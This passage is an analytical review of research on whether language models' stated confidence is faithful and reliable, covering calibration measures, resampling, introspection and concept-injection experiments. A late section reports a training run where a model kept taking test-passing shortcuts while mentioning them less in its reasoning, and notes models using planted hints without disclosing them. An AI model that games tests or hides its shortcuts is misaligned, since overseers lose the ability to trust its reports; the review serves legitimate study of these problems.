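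On this view, "I am confident" means that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" means that it might well give a different one. But most readers who see "I'm confident it was 1961" in an answer about Obama's birth would take the confidence to be about the year he was born, not about what the model would write next time. The measure has the same mismatch, since it compares a reader's estimate of whether the answer is true with how often the model repeats it. Making these two numbers match helps the reader only if the answers that a model repeats tend to be true.

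Internal confidence also depends on how researchers sample the model's answers. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each word. At zero, the model always picks the most likely word and repeats almost every answer, so it would count as certain about almost everything. Whether "I'm fairly sure" is faithful to the model's internal confidence could therefore depend on the temperature.

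Averaging faithfulness over many answers can be misleading too. Suppose a model has an internal confidence of 1 in 90% of its answers and 0.2 in the rest, and always sounds completely certain. Its average faithfulness is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92, although it never expresses doubt. The usual remedy is to average within each band of internal confidence, then across the bands. Yona and colleagues report that leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7 on this measure, where 1 is perfect.

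They describe 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording has nothing to do with its internal confidence, which is correct for a model that always sounds certain. But a model that expressed 50% confidence in every answer would score about 0.75 across ten equal bands, because it would be off by only 0.25 on average. A good overall score should therefore be backed by separate results for high and low internal confidence.

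### Why faithfulness looks easier than knowing one's errors

A model is faithful if the confidence it expresses matches its own behaviour. This is less demanding than separating its right answers from its wrong ones, which requires information about the world that the model may lack. Yona and colleagues argue that faithfulness is possible in principle because the model already contains everything needed for it. If its internal confidence is 0.6, the model has to detect that and choose suitable words, but it does not have to determine whether 0.6 is a good estimate of the truth. Developers can check the result without an answer key by asking the question again.

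The argument establishes that there is a definite level of confidence for a model to report, but a model may still be unable to report it. Researchers get the figure of 0.6 from 20 answers, whereas the model has to express it while writing just one.

Yona and colleagues acknowledge that training creates further difficulties. Developers can teach a model to hedge by giving it examples, but the right amount of hedging changes as the model learns. An example that teaches it to answer "I don't know" becomes a bad example once it has learned the fact. The later stages of training, which make a model helpful and safe, also tend to make it overconfident. A model might also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question contains a rare name, and only tests of its access to its own internal states could rule this out.

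### What declining to answer would cost

Yona and colleagues argue that a third option is needed because models cannot simply decline the questions they would get wrong. In their simulation, a model with an AUROC of 0.71 had to give up 52% of its right answers to reduce its error rate from 25% to 5%. They drew the confidence scores for right and wrong answers from two overlapping distributions, chosen to resemble published results for real models. They then adjusted the scores to be almost perfectly calibrated, so that any remaining loss of right answers would come from the overlap.

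For every 100 questions, the model withholds 20 of its 25 wrong answers and 39 of its 75 right ones, so it answers only 41. The 5 remaining wrong answers meet the 5% target, which is a share of all questions, but they make up about 12% of the answers given. With the same two distributions, reducing errors to 5% of the answers given would mean withholding about 97% of the right answers.

The share of right answers lost falls as discrimination improves, to about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85, but AUROC alone does not determine that share. Model B's AUROC is only 0.82, yet withholding its "45%" answers leaves 3 wrong answers and loses 24% of the right ones, a better trade-off than in the simulation at 0.85. Yona and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the whole curve of right answers lost against errors avoided.

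The published AUROCs behind the argument, mostly between 0.70 and 0.85, come from older models. For example, GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini reached 0.68 to 0.72 when writing biographies. Results from 2026 vary more. Cacioli tested the stated confidence of 33 models on a large multiple-choice exam and found AUROCs from 0.50 to 0.81. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.765 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.649. The average for factual recall questions was 0.70, so the old range still holds for many recent models.

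Some results are well above it. On medical multiple-choice questions, GPT-6 Luna Decisions reached 0.895 in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, and GPT-5 reached 0.919 in a 108-trial pilot, *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026). The highest figures come from Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), who asked trivia questions without answer options in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5.

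Yona and colleagues wrote that 0.95, the level at which the simulated loss of correct answers fell below 5%, was far above anything reported for tasks that depend on knowledge. DeepSeek Flash's result reaches 0.95, but the model made only 9 errors on 99 questions, so the figure is imprecise. The original argument also concerned obscure facts, while trivia questions tend to cover better-known ones. Models may now be able to decline to answer questions about common knowledge without losing many correct answers, but there is no comparable evidence for obscure facts.

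Models rarely decline to answer unless something encourages them to. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, models from six laboratories answered every question, but the audit gave no credit for abstaining. Of the 167 wrong answers that included a confidence figure, 120 (72%) had one of about 80% or more.

Yona and colleagues propose that a model should answer and hedge, as Model B does. Suppose its internal confidence is 60% on each of 100 answers, and 60 of them are right. If it hedges, the user still gets the 60 right answers, and the 40 wrong ones come with a warning. But all 100 carry the same warning, so she has to find out for herself which 40 are wrong. Hedging is an improvement only if she has some way to do that.

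### Sydney, twenty times out of twenty

Suppose a model says the capital of Australia is Sydney, and gives the same answer in all 20 samples. Its internal confidence is 1, so the faithful report is "certain", even though the capital is Canberra. Answering "Sydney, but I'm not sure" would have given the user a reason to check, but it would have lowered the model's faithfulness score.

Errors like this are common enough to matter. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, looked for wrong answers that a model repeated in all 15 further samples. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many repeated errors or slightly more. A standard method for detecting errors, which measures how much the samples vary in meaning, had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 for varying errors but 0.36 to 0.54 for repeated ones, which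 is no better than chance.

Those models are old now, but Meyer and colleagues found the same pattern in newer ones. They drew three more answers to each question. DeepSeek Flash made 9 errors, and in 4 of them all three new answers agreed with the original. The same was true of 2 of Claude Sonnet 5's 8 errors. With 20 samples, the answers might have varied in some of these cases.

Their results also raise a harder problem for the view. Agreement between samples had an AUROC of only 0.765 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.790 for Sonnet 5, while the models' stated confidence reached 0.956 and 0.937. Training these models to report that agreement as their confidence would have made their stated confidence a worse guide to whether they were right. More samples would probably narrow the difference, because agreement among three can take only four values, but errors repeated in every sample would still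 count as certain.

For other models, an internal measure of confidence predicts correctness better than stated confidence does. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), which tested models including GPT-4o, reports AUROCs of only 0.53 to 0.60 for stated confidence, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for a calibrated measure based on the probabilities the models computed for their answers. Reporting that internal measure would have helped users of those models. So whether faithfulness improves second-order reliability depends on the model, and faithfulness may help less as models get better at estimating directly whether they are right.

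Faithfulness is a form of honesty, because a faithful model does not sound sure when its internal confidence is low. But it does not guarantee second-order reliability. A model that gives the same answer every time to each of 100 questions, and says it is certain of them all, is perfectly faithful. If it gets 75 right, its AUROC is 0.5, because it expresses the same confidence in its right and wrong answers.

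A model could also be useful without being faithful. Suppose it has learned in training that it often names a country's largest city when asked for the capital. Asked for the capital of Australia, it might answer "Sydney, perhaps 50%", even though it would say Sydney every time. By the resampling measure this is unfaithful, but it doesn't seem dishonest. A person who always thinks of Sydney first, but knows she mixes up capitals, can sincerely say she isn't sure. A model's knowledge of its own mistakes may be as much a part of its internal state as its tendency to repeat an answer.

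There is some evidence that models contain this kind of information. Tan and colleagues trained small networks, called probes, to predict errors from a model's internal activity. On repeated errors, the probes had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 when the training and test questions came from the same dataset, and 0.69 to 0.79 when they came from different ones. The probes predicted repeated errors less well than errors that varied, but much better than comparing samples did.

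### The reply about honest mistakes

Yona and colleagues accept that a model like the one in the Sydney case is still hallucinating. They call its error a faithful hallucination and an "honest mistake", and say that only more knowledge can correct it. Faithful uncertainty would deal with cases in which the model is undecided, while developers would keep working to reduce its confident errors. They compare such a model to a doctor who doesn't know everything, but whom patients trust because she distinguishes a diagnosis she is certain of from a hypothesis she is testing.

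The division of labour is reasonable, but the comparison with a doctor assumes that she has second-order reliability as well as faithfulness. Patients rely on the diagnoses a doctor is certain of because these are usually right. If half of them were wrong, her sincerity would be little help, and a patient would do better with a colleague whose certainty was a better sign that the diagnosis was right.

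Using a second model also seems to help, so more knowledge is probably not the only remedy. Different models tend to repeat different errors. Of the cases where Qwen2.5-14B made the same mistake every time, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made that mistake in only 9.6%, according to Tan and colleagues. They improved their probes by adding a second model's internal activity, while *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses only the text other models produce. If a second model answered "Canberra", that would at least show that the answer needs checking.

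Rewording the question can also help show whether the original wording caused an error. Kim and colleagues vary the phrasing, instructions and sampling settings, without adding hints, to see whether a model ever produces the right answer. If "Name Australia's capital city" produces "Canberra", the model has stored the fact but the original wording didn't elicit it. About ten rewordings were usually enough to distinguish this kind of error from one that persists however the question is asked. Repeating the original question 20 times would not have revealed the difference.

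Yona and colleagues also want AI agents, which can search the web or use other software, to consult their internal confidence when deciding whether to look something up. But in the Sydney case, an agent that searched only when it was unsure would never check the capital of Australia. For facts that matter, a developer would have to make the agent search even when it was certain.

Faithfulness saves a user some work. If the model faithfully reports that it is unsure, she learns what she would otherwise have found out by asking several times and comparing the answers. If it reports that it is certain, she learns that asking again is pointless. But to decide whether to act on the answer, she also needs to know how often the model is right about such questions when it is certain, which no faithfulness score measures.

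### Attempts to measure and train it

In *SelfReflect*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2026) wanted a model to describe every answer it might give and how likely it was to give each one, which is more demanding than stating how sure it is. If a model usually answered Paris when asked repeatedly for the main city of France, but sometimes answered Marseille or Toulouse, a good reply might be that the city is probably Paris but could be either of the others.

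To score such a summary, they draw 50 answers from the model, then hide a word in another of its answers. A second model predicts the hidden word twice, once after reading the 50 answers and once after reading only the summary. If the summary contains the same information as the answers, the two predictions should match. The SelfReflect score is the average distance between them, so lower is better. In their 2025 version, *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, a good summary scored better than one with altered facts in 99.8% of cases, and better than one that left out some possibilities in 94.2%.

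They then tested 20 models on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. Asking a model to summarise its possible answers, with or without reasoning first, did not consistently beat a plain answer and often did worse. For Qwen2.5 72B, a plain answer scored 0.091, a summary 0.094 and a summary after reasoning 0.096. On 36% of questions, its reasoning led it to offer several possibilities when its samples contained only one. The 2026 version adds that explicit fine-tuning did not solve the problem either.

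Models did much better when the researchers drew several answers and gave them back to the model to summarise. With 20 answers, Qwen2.5 72B's score improved to 84. So the models could describe the spread of their answers once they had seen it, but could not work it out in advance. A developer could build the extra sampling into a product, although it took about three times as long as a plain answer. On one dataset, the summaries were also more likely to contain the true answer (76%, compared with 71% for plain answers). Sampling would not help with Sydney, because if all the samples say "Sydney", the ideal summary is just "Sydney".

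In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu, Yona and colleagues (2026) had more success with an easier target, training small open models to write a confidence score after each sentence. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high reward. The model writes several responses to a question, and the agreement among them measures its internal confidence. The reward is higher when the scores match this measure, and it also depends on whether the answers are correct, the scores match the facts and the format is right.

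In a new step, the model also predicts how faithful its scores were. Suppose it estimates that 90% of its sentences had faithful scores, but the true share is 60%. The squared error is 0.09, so the self-assessment score is 1 − 0.09 = 0.91. If the response was more faithful than average for its group, training multiplies its faithfulness advantage by 1 + 0.91 = 1.91. A perfect prediction would have doubled the advantage. Among faithful responses, the model therefore learns most from those it judged accurately.

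Liu and colleagues trained the models on 2,000 questions from a single dataset and tested them on ten datasets. They scored faithfulness with a refined version of the banded average.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With metacognitive feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70 and GPT-5 0.61 with a special prompt but no such training. The trained models also improved about equally at every level of internal confidence, which a model that always wrote "50%" could not do. Accuracy rose from 31% to 41% for Llama and from 55% to 57% for Qwen. Liu and colleagues had a separate Google model rewrite the responses to turn the scores into phrases such as "probably", so the small models did not choose those words themselves.

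These results are good evidence that developers can train faithfulness and that it carries over to new kinds of question, but weaker evidence about second-order reliability. Liu and colleagues also report a Brier score for how well internal confidence matched correctness, where lower is better. For Qwen, the score was 0.19 with metacognitive feedback and 0.26 with ordinary reinforcement learning. For Llama, the corresponding scores were 0.26 and 0.20, so the more faithful version's internal confidence matched correctness less well.

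They say that the trade-off between matching internal confidence and matching the facts is inherent, and that the choice depends on the application. In the Sydney case, the faithfulness part of the reward favours a score of 100%, while the part for matching the facts favours a score near zero. The model can satisfy both only if it stops answering "Sydney".

Another approach is to train a model to admit what it has done wrong. Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025). According to Yona and colleagues, models learned to confess to intentional safety violations, but the ability did not carry over to hallucinations. They say this is because a model cannot report an error that it does not internally represent. For example, a model that is certain about Sydney would have no error to report.

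That explanation fits the result, but Tan and colleagues' probes suggest another. If a model's internal activity contains some information about even its repeated errors, the training may have failed to teach the model to use that information. A better method might then get a model to warn its user about Sydney, which would be more useful to her than a faithful report of certainty.

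## The view that a model's reports about itself are weak evidence

A model can faithfully report its internal confidence to its user only if it can report on itself at all, and sceptics doubt that it can. They argue that when a model writes "I'm not sure", the words may come from its training or from imitating how people write. Some philosophers also deny that anything a language model does counts as introspection. These arguments are strongest against reports of feelings, and they need to be assessed separately for reports of doubt.

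### Training that shapes the report

*The Inconsistency Critique* (Petruzella, 2025) describes a "credibility trap". If a developer trains a model to deny that it is conscious, its denials may be mere compliance. If the model is trained to claim consciousness, its claims may only reflect that training, and if it is trained to express uncertainty, the uncertainty may be a performance. Petruzella thinks no method of training avoids the trap, because any training that affects what a model outputs about its inner states gives observers an explanation for the output other than those states.

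The trap covers "I'm not sure" as well, because the model may have learned that people like a modest tone.

But the origin of a signal doesn't settle how reliable it is. When a factory adjusts a thermometer until its readings match a reference, the buyer has more reason to trust them. Similarly, if a developer rewards a model for confidence that matches whether its answers are right, the training makes the model's reports more informative. The credibility trap is a good reason not to believe a report just because a model produced it, but a user may have other reasons to believe it.

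Petruzella is only partly sceptical, and points out that models also learned the date of the Battle of Hastings from human writing, yet nobody rejects the date for that reason. Petruzella therefore thinks it is inconsistent to weigh a model's statements about history but dismiss its statements about feelings without examining them. Petruzella accepts that there is a real difference, because people can look up the date of the battle, but doubts that it is decisive. Researchers may find indirect checks on feelings, such as whether a model's reports stay consistent over time or match activity inside it.

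### Reports with an answer key

Petruzella sorts models' statements about themselves into four types. A statement can describe a limit on the model's knowledge ("I'm uncertain about this claim"), describe how the model tends to behave ("I would prefer not to write this"), use the language of feeling ("I find this problem interesting"), or claim conscious experience ("there's something it's like to do this").

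Researchers can score a model's doubt against the truth, whatever caused the model to express it. This avoids the credibility trap, but only where the model's doubt has been tested. There is currently no accepted way to avoid the trap for feelings. If a model reports that 70 of 100 problems were interesting, researchers have no list of the problems that really interested it to check the report against.

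Many sentences mix the two kinds of report. If a model says "I'm worried that I have the dose wrong", a pharmacist can check the dose but not whether the model feels worried. A model may also say it is unsure because a council's parking rules might have changed. Looking up the rules would not show whether that was the real cause of its doubt.

Experiments give reason to doubt models' explanations of their own reasoning. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which researchers planted hints about the answer in the prompt. Models used the hints but usually didn't mention them in their written reasoning. A user can therefore have good reason to believe that a model is likely to be wrong but much less reason to believe its explanation of why.

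### Imitating people who are unsure

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, observes that training text contains many examples of people introspecting, which gives models "a playbook for *acting* like introspective agents". Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, is more pessimistic, and thinks models are almost uniquely unsuited to giving trustworthy reports about themselves, because they retain a compressed version of much of what people have written and their training rewards plausible and pleasing replies.

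A model could seem to know its own limits when it is only imitating how people express doubt. People tend to hedge about exact dates and obscure names. A model that hedged about the same things would often hedge when it was wrong, because many questions that are hard for people are also hard for models. Its AUROC could be well above 0.5, but its doubt would reflect a typical person's limits instead of its own. It might hedge about the cube root of 4,913, which it can work out easily, and sound certain about any question that people find easy but it gets wrong.

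A good test score doesn't refute this argument, since imitation could have produced the score. A model that imitates would still be useful to someone whose questions resemble those in the test. Its reports would be most misleading where its strengths differ from people's, and such cases may become more common as models improve at tasks that few people can do.

### Whether models introspect at all

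In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova argues against a "lightweight account" of introspection. In the version proposed by the philosophers François Kammerer and Keith Frankish, a system introspects if it represents its own current mental states and can use those representations to control its behaviour. A model that detected its own uncertainty and then searched the web might qualify. Zakharova raises three challenges, conceding more to the other side with each, and thinks any one of them is enough.

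One argument for this view is that introspection takes time, so it needs a subject who lasts through it. A model that writes "I feel unsure" may only be playing a character, much as a novel can contain the introspective diary of someone who doesn't exist. The diary at least has an author, but Zakharova doubts that there is anyone comparable behind a chat. Following the philosopher Jonathan Birch, Zakharova argues that machines in different data centres may handle successive replies, and that only a written record of the conversation connects them. Derek Parfit's theory holds that a person needs no self beyond connected memories, beliefs and desires, but even this theory requires those connections to have the right kind of cause. Zakharova thinks a transcript does not provide it.

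Someone might reply that a subject could exist for just a moment and still introspect. Zakharova then appeals to a feature of introspection that the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker described. A person may be wrong about whether what she feels is hunger, but she can't sensibly think that someone is hungry and wonder whether it is her. Zakharova argues that models' reports about themselves leave room for mistakes about whose state is being reported.

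In one experiment, Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan asked a model to estimate its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. The model could often tell from text it had just written whether the setting was low or high. Anyone else could have reasoned the same way from that text. Zakharova compares this to a person who rereads her own muddled paragraph about elephants and concludes that its writer was anxious. That person could draw the same conclusion from a stranger's paragraph.

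The remaining objection to the lightweight account is that it counts too many things as introspection. A smart heating system monitors the temperature in every room, adjusts itself and sends reports to its owner's phone, but nobody thinks it introspects. Kammerer and Frankish could reply that a heating system has no mental states to monitor. Zakharova answers that their account doesn't require a system to represent its states *as* mental, so the monitoring could work the same way in a system with mental states and in one without.

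These challenges matter less for a model's stated doubt than for its stated feelings. The owner of the heating system can rely on its reports without thinking that anything in the house feels cold. Similarly, someone who treats a model's "70%" as an instrument reading needs the figure to be a good guide to whether the answer is right, which doesn't require the model to have a lasting self. But "I'm enjoying this" can't be true if there is nobody to enjoy anything. The challenges do count against treating "I'm not sure" as a person's testimony about her own mind.

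If a model judges its own reliability only from text that anyone can read, an outsider with the same text could judge it equally well. Zakharova suggests testing whether models judge their own output better than they judge other models' output.

### Predictions that an outsider could not make

Philosophers use the term "privileged access" for the ability to know one's own states in a way that others can't. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger. A hungry person knows she is hungry without having to watch herself, but everyone else has to infer it from her expression, words or physical measurements.

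A model can express useful doubt about its answers without privileged access to its own internal states. It could learn which kinds of question it usually gets wrong, as an observer could, and report that accurately. But doubt based on information from inside the model could also warn the user about errors that a second model would miss, and it might still work on new kinds of question, where the visible signs of difficulty are unfamiliar.

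In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues tested whether a model has access to information about itself beyond what its behaviour shows. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, they trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, such as which of two options it would choose. They trained a second model on records of the first model's behaviour and asked it for the same predictions. The first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately, which suggests that it used internal information that the records did not contain.

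Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that this is privileged access but point out that the model needed special training for the task and may have made its predictions by silently running through the answer it would give. A person asked how she would answer a question about the capital of Australia can do the same by noticing what comes to mind. But one silent run would not show a model how often it would repeat the answer, so it would need something more to report its confidence.

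Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) found no such advantage when they asked models about language, for example whether a sentence was grammatical. A language model also assigns each sentence a probability, which serves as a measurable internal judgement. If a model had privileged access to these probabilities, its stated judgements should match its own probabilities better than they match another model's, but they did not. The comparison with other models is needed because models trained on similar text agree about most sentences, so a model's judgements could match its own probabilities fairly well without any access to them.

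Lederman and Mahowald (2026) note in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that these were fairly small models. In separate work, Song and colleagues also examined self-reports of temperature and, according to *In-Context Neurofeedback*, found that the model relied on surface cues anyone could use, which supports Zakharova's interpretation of the original experiment.

The results of Binder and Song conflict less than they seem to. Binder's team trained its models to predict themselves, while Song's team studied an ability that would have had to emerge without such training. Models may report poorly on themselves by default but still be able to improve on some tasks with training, as Liu and colleagues' small models did when trained for faithfulness.

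Singh and colleagues show how easily a test can make a model seem to have access to its own internal activity. In an earlier experiment, researchers had sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's internal activity while it read them. The model could then learn from examples which group a new sentence belonged to. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers given only a basic numerical representation of the input words did as well as the model or better. In a related test, they trained the detector that defined the groups on randomly shuffled labels, so that the groups no longer followed the meaning of the sentences. The model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would reach by always guessing the more common group.

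The same check would apply to stated doubt. If a program that reads only the question can predict a model's errors as well as the model's own confidence does, the confidence adds nothing to what an outsider could predict from the question.

### Games that avoid self-report

Ackerman studies what models do instead of asking them to describe themselves. Researchers who study animals have to work this way, so they let an animal opt out of a hard trial and see whether it opts out of the ones it would have failed. In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model tries to help its team get as many difficult questions right as possible. It either answers each question or passes it to a teammate, whose results on earlier questions it has seen. Ackerman had already tested each model alone, so he knew which questions it had got wrong. A model that could detect its own uncertainty would pass more of those questions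 to its teammate.

Many of the 17 models did so, but only slightly. Ackerman used a partial correlation to measure the link between having been right before and choosing to answer, after removing the effect of visible features such as a question's topic and length. A value of 1 would mean that the choices matched correctness perfectly, and 0 would mean no link. The highest value across all models and the four question sets was 0.3.

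That figure combines two possible weaknesses. A model might fail to detect its internal confidence, or it might detect it perfectly and still choose badly because that confidence was a poor guide to the truth. The second was a real problem, since the probabilities that models gave their answers had AUROCs of only 0.5 to 0.75. Ackerman therefore also compared the models' choices with how widely they spread their probabilities across the possible answers. The best model scored nearly 0.5 on this measure of access to internal confidence.

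The model's self-knowledge seldom helped the team. Suppose a model gets 50% of questions right alone and its teammate gets 60%. The team would score 50% if the model always answered and 60% if it always passed, so the model's self-knowledge helps only if the team scores above 60%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model to beat both strategies on any question set, by 5.4 percentage points on science questions and 8.6 on factual ones.

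In many cases, visible signs of difficulty influenced the models at least as much as their own uncertainty did. Ackerman asked the models what share of college-educated people would know each answer. These estimates, together with features such as topic, often predicted the models' choices at least as well as their earlier uncertainty did. Some cues were misleading. Several models were more likely to pass on questions with numerical answers, although they had done better than average on those. This is to be expected if the imitation argument is right, since the models were partly acting on what a person would find hard. But some link with their own uncertainty remained after Ackerman controlled for such cues, so imitation is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

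Models may also have had information that they did not use. OpenAI's models nearly always answered more questions themselves than they should have. Ackerman suggests that training had made them reluctant to defer. A model with that habit might also express too little doubt in ordinary conversation.

Another test, the Second Chance Game, required a model to work out what it would answer rather than how sure it was. Ackerman showed the model a question from the earlier test but not the answer it had given, told it that this answer was wrong, whether or not that was true, and asked for a different one. Since any change in wording can change some answers, Ackerman compared the results with a version in which the model was told only that its answer had been "lost in transmission". At best, models changed their answers about half as much as they should have. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini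 succeeded on both question sets in a way that Ackerman could not explain by other strategies, such as picking at random.

The newest models in these games date from August 2025, and newer models tended to do better than older ones, so the figures may understate what current models can do.

### Detecting an injected thought

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested this more directly by changing a model's internal state and checking whether its report changed too. To create a pattern for "dust", Lindsey recorded the model's activity after the request "Tell me about dust" and subtracted its average activity after similar requests about other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject thoughts into it, added the pattern to its activity and asked whether it detected one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the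 word and also identified the concept.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when Lindsey used the best injection strength and the best layer, or stage of processing. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one, so its true false-alarm rate is probably below about 3%. The injections did not make it more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, so a general bias toward yes does not explain the result. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and then added that the ocean was calm.

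Another of Lindsey's experiments bears on Zakharova's argument about public information. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply, where it made no sense, and the model later described it as an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's activity before that reply, the model described the word as intentional. The visible text was the same in both versions, so the model's answer must have depended on something a reader of the transcript could not see.

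Other researchers reproduced the main result in 2026. *Latent Introspection* did so in an open model, Qwen-32B, with an injection that ended before the model had to answer. Lederman and Mahowald used 821 concepts and two much larger open models. At the best layer, and excluding incoherent replies, Qwen3-235B detected 54% of injections and Llama 3.1 405B detected 32%. Neither gave a false alarm, though only 30 Qwen trials and 50 Llama trials had no injection.

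The models were much worse at identifying what the researchers had injected. Qwen named the right concept in at most 14% of trials and Llama in at most 13%. About three quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and then make up the content. They compare this to an influential theory of human introspection, which holds that people often invent explanations for what they have noticed in themselves.

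Other checks also weakened the evidence for detection. In 29% of trials with an injection at one setting, Qwen reported feeling as though it had hands. At many layers, it was as likely to report an injected thought in another model as in itself. Lederman and Mahowald still found an effect at layers where correct reports were more common than these false ones.

Singh and colleagues tested whether the models were detecting injections at all. Instead of altering a model's activity, they wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had detected real injections much as Claude had, often reported these prompts as injections too. When asked to choose between an injection, a manipulated prompt and neither, the models could not reliably tell them apart. Singh and colleagues could not repeat the test on the Claude models Lindsey used, because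 nobody outside Anthropic can inject patterns into them.

They conclude that the models may be reacting to anything irregular. They also argue that a simple rule could pass the original test by printing "my activations were altered" whenever internal activity exceeded a certain level. They would not count this as introspection, because the rule would respond to the activity without representing anything about it.

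A model that reacts to anything irregular could still help a user decide which answers to check, even if it gives the wrong reason for its reaction. "Something is wrong here" means nearly the same to her as "I'm not sure." But none of these injection experiments tested whether the irregularities that models detect coincide with wrong answers, and a model that answers "Sydney" every time may show nothing irregular when it does so.

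A model may also detect something without reporting it. In trials where Lederman and Mahowald's models denied an injection, the middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than in trials without an injection. Later layers then suppressed this signal. If something similar happens with doubt, some reports may be poor because the model fails to express information it has, and better training might correct this. Lindsey's results suggest that training matters, since no model tested before its later stages of training detected injections more often than it gave false alarms.

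### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Training can also suppress a model's reports about its own behavior. Models trained by rewarding success on tasks sometimes learn to take shortcuts, such as making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the model did not take fewer of them.

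Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26% during the run. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so someone looking for shortcuts by reading its reasoning would have missed more than a third of them by the end. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause. The run was small, and Google did not use it for any released model.

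This is direct evidence for the sceptics' claim that training can change a model's report without a matching change in what the report describes. Training could also change how much doubt a model expresses. If raters prefer a confident tone, a model can get better marks by leaving out "I'm not sure", even if its answers are wrong as often as before.

The accident concerned shortcuts that a model mentioned in its working, and the published figures do not cover its confidence in its answers, so it does not show that current models hide their doubts. It also does not show that all training on self-reports makes the reports worse. The penalty gave the model a reason to stop mentioning shortcuts, whether or not it stopped taking them. A reward for confidence that matches the facts gives a model no such reason to hide a doubt, because the model loses marks whenever it sounds certain and is wrong.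 OpenAI's confession training is also meant to make admissions more common.

A developer can also detect a model's loss of doubt more easily than a hidden shortcut. The developer can ask questions with known answers and check whether the model still gives lower confidence to its wrong answers than to its right ones. This test would have to be repeated after further training, because anyone who had checked Google's model at the start of its training run would have greatly overestimated how much its reasoning revealed at the end.

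## Is it really a separate requirement?

Training can change what a model reports about its work without changing the work itself, so the reports and the work are at least partly independent. A critic could accept this and still deny that second-order reliability is a separate requirement. A doctor's skill at reading X-rays is partly independent of her skill at taking blood, but both are part of being a good doctor. The critic would say that judging how likely its last answer is to be right is likewise one more task that a model can do well or badly. On this view, a demand for second-order reliability is just a demand for more first-order reliability.

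Critics add that a system that never erred would not need to assess itself. They also ask why the judging should stop at two levels. If a model must judge its answers because they may be wrong, then its judgements, which may also be wrong, would seem to need judging too.

### One more task to get right

A developer can count self-assessment as one of a model's tasks, but adding it to the total score hides what a user needs to know. Suppose a test asks 100 factual questions and follows each with "Was that right?" A model that gets 75 facts right and always replies "yes" also gets 75 follow-ups right, for a total of 150 out of 200. Model B, if it replied "yes" to its "95%" answers and "no" to its "45%" answers, would get 79 follow-ups right, for a total of 154. The totals are almost the same, although B's replies would point its user to 22 errors and the other model's to none.

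Self-assessment also differs from other tasks because, even if it is one more task, the user relies on it to decide when to rely on the model's other answers. If a model misjudges whether its answer about the capital of Australia is right, she may act on a wrong answer or throw away a right one.

A system that never erred would not need to flag wrong answers, because it would have none. People would still need to know that they could count on it, as Jones's idea of rich trustworthiness implies, but they could learn that from its record. Real systems do err. Signals that an answer may be wrong lose value as errors become rarer, but how quickly depends on how bad an error is.

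Suppose a user has 1,000 answers and considers an error as bad as ten checks. If 75% of the answers are right and she has no signals of which ones are wrong, she should check all 1,000. Perfect signals would reduce that to 250 checks, saving her 750. If 99.9% are right, she should accept them all, including the one error. Perfect signals would replace that error with one check, saving her the equivalent of only nine checks. But if an error could kill someone and she considers it as bad as 100,000 checks, she should check every answer even at 99.9%, and perfect signals would save her 999 checks. Better first-order reliability can therefore make the signals redundant for someone choosing films long before it makes them redundant for someone prescribing drugs.

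### Two levels of competence

The philosopher Ernest Sosa gives a reason to think that being reliable about one's own reliability adds something that greater reliability alone could not. He compares believing something to shooting at a target. An archer may hit a target through skill, but a hunter also has to choose which shots to take. She could skilfully hit an animal so far away that she should not have risked the arrow. Sosa calls a belief that is true through the believer's competence "animal knowledge". His "reflective knowledge" also requires a competent view of how well founded the belief is.

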